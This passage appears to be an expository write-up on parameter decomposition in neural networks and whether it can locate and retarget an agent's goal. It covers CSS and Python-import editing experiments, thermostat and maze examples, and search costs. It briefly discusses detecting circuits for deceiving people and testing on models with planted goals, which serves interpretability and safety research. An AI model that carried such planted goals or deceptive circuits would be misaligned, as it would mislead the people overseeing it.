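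For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit, with fewer side effects both near emoticons and elsewhere. An adapter trained on ten examples had fewer side effects nearby but more elsewhere. They acknowledge that they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. The adapters' training examples came from places where the chosen subcomponent was important, so the adapters benefited from the decomposition too.

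### Decomposing only part of a model

A researcher looking for a goal may not need every component. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version of the method explains only how the model handles chosen inputs, and leaves everything else in one large component per matrix. It still trains on ordinary text, so that the small components don't interfere with how the model handles that text. On the toy network with 100 inputs, targeting three of them recovered exactly the three correct mechanisms in about 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

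Vigouroux and Sharkey then targeted CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only from these subcomponents predicted CSS much as the original did but failed on other languages. Removing only the model's ability to predict CSS was harder, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents also help predict other text, and removing them all would have damaged those predictions. The researchers therefore looked for individual subcomponents specific to CSS.

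Vigouroux and Sharkey's most relevant experiment for retargeting used a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its token matrices. The model had memorised two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Targeting these two phrases produced 248 subcomponents. They picked two pairs of subcomponents that seemed specific to one phrase or the other, then swapped the write directions within each pair and rescaled them. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions on most other text barely changed.

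This is stronger evidence of location than training new values, because the edit used only directions already in the model. But Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that a memorised phrase is an easy target. They also warn that a network may have several mechanisms for the same task. The decomposition could then reproduce the behaviour with some of them and leave the rest in the leftover component, so an edit to a goal could miss a second copy of it.

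### Doubts about larger models

An announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, are less confident. They argue that a matrix has many possible decompositions, that weights alone can't show which one the model uses, and that a signal from the model's final output is a poor guide to matrices deep inside a large network.

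Their own method learns features of the activations and components of the weights together, and each feature switches one component on or off. It also trains the active components so that their outputs add up to the output of the matrix they belong to. In a test on one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, a language model was given five examples and had to pick the one that did not belong to a component. It succeeded 62% of the time with the new method's components and 20% of the time, no better than chance, with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

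The difference may be partly due to settings, because Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that their own method needs careful tuning for each new model. The comparison also covered only one matrix from each of three models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues' method does not require that the components add up to the original weights, or that the decomposition still hold when components are removed in any combination. Those requirements are valuable for finding a goal because they should make the effects of editing one component on the rest of the model predictable.

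### Searching the components for a goal

With *C* components, there are *C* to test individually and *C*(*C* − 1)/2 pairs, or about *C*²/2. The table compares the number of sets of subcomponents in Bushnaq and colleagues' model with the number of sets of individual weights.

| Size of set | Sets of weights | Sets of subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 million | 9,972 |
| 2 | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ | 49.7 million |
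| 3 | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |

If each retraining run takes an hour, a thousand machines could test every subcomponent individually in about ten hours and every pair in under six years. Testing every larger set soon becomes impractical. If a goal used as many subcomponents as closing an angle bracket does, there would be about 10³⁵¹ sets of that size. A targeted decomposition with 248 subcomponents is more manageable because it has only 30,628 pairs. The greedy method, which freezes one subcomponent at a time, would take 248 tests on it, or about ten days on one machine.

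Decomposition may also divide a network in a way that doesn't suit a search for goals, as the thermostat shows. If we treat each bias as a weight on a constant input of 1, the first layer has rows (−1, 20) and (1, −20). The second row is the negative of the first, so one subcomponent can represent the whole matrix. It reads how far the temperature is above 20 degrees and sends the result to the two hidden units with opposite signs. Changing its read direction from (1, −20) to (1, −22) changes both biases at once, which is the edit the designer would make.

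However, the frequency loss is lower with one subcomponent per hidden unit than with a single subcomponent that always matters. Only the first hidden unit has any effect below 20 degrees, and only the second does above 20, so each subcomponent would matter on about half of the inputs. This split gives a heating part and a cooling part, each with its own copy of the target. Changing either part alone can raise the target to 22, so a search over single subcomponents would stop at one of these changes without finding the designer's edit.

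Grouping the subcomponents afterwards would not fix this, because Bushnaq and colleagues' procedure joins subcomponents that tend to be important at the same time, and the heating and cooling parts never are. In a maze agent that only seeks stars, grouping could instead merge a skill with the goal, because the agent uses both its ability to see walls and its preference for stars at nearly every step.

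In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader raised a similar concern. The method looks for parts that matter on few tokens, but circuits for deceiving people or steering towards an outcome might be active on a large share of them. According to the reply, the method had found two subcomponents that direct attention to the previous token, and these are used on nearly every token. The same reply acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating many circuits that were all in use on every token, but it could in principle separate frequently used circuits if they were not always used together.

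That suggests training or decomposing an agent on varied situations. If some mazes contain only walls and an exit, and others also contain stars and gems, the parts that detect walls should be important in more mazes than the parts that respond to stars. There is less of this variation when a network has only one goal, or a goal that applies everywhere, such as pleasing the user.

Each candidate would still need a retargeting test, because importance values, like ablation scores, show only what a behaviour depends on. Retraining one subcomponent on a new reward amounts to training a rank-one adapter, so it would need a size-matched control that retrains other subcomponents of the same matrix equally well. Swapping write directions, as in the Python experiment, is a more demanding test, but it requires an agent that already has a subcomponent for the new goal.

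Nobody appears to have published a decomposition of an agent trained by reinforcement learning or of a model with a planted goal, though either would be a useful test. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying their method to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. This would suit a model with a planted goal if the fine-tuning changed all of its weights rather than just a small adapter. The Sokoban network would be harder, but it has only 1.3 million parameters, and researchers already know which kernels extend its routes. A method that failed to separate those kernels from the ones that detect targets would be unlikely to isolate a goal in a network that nobody understands.
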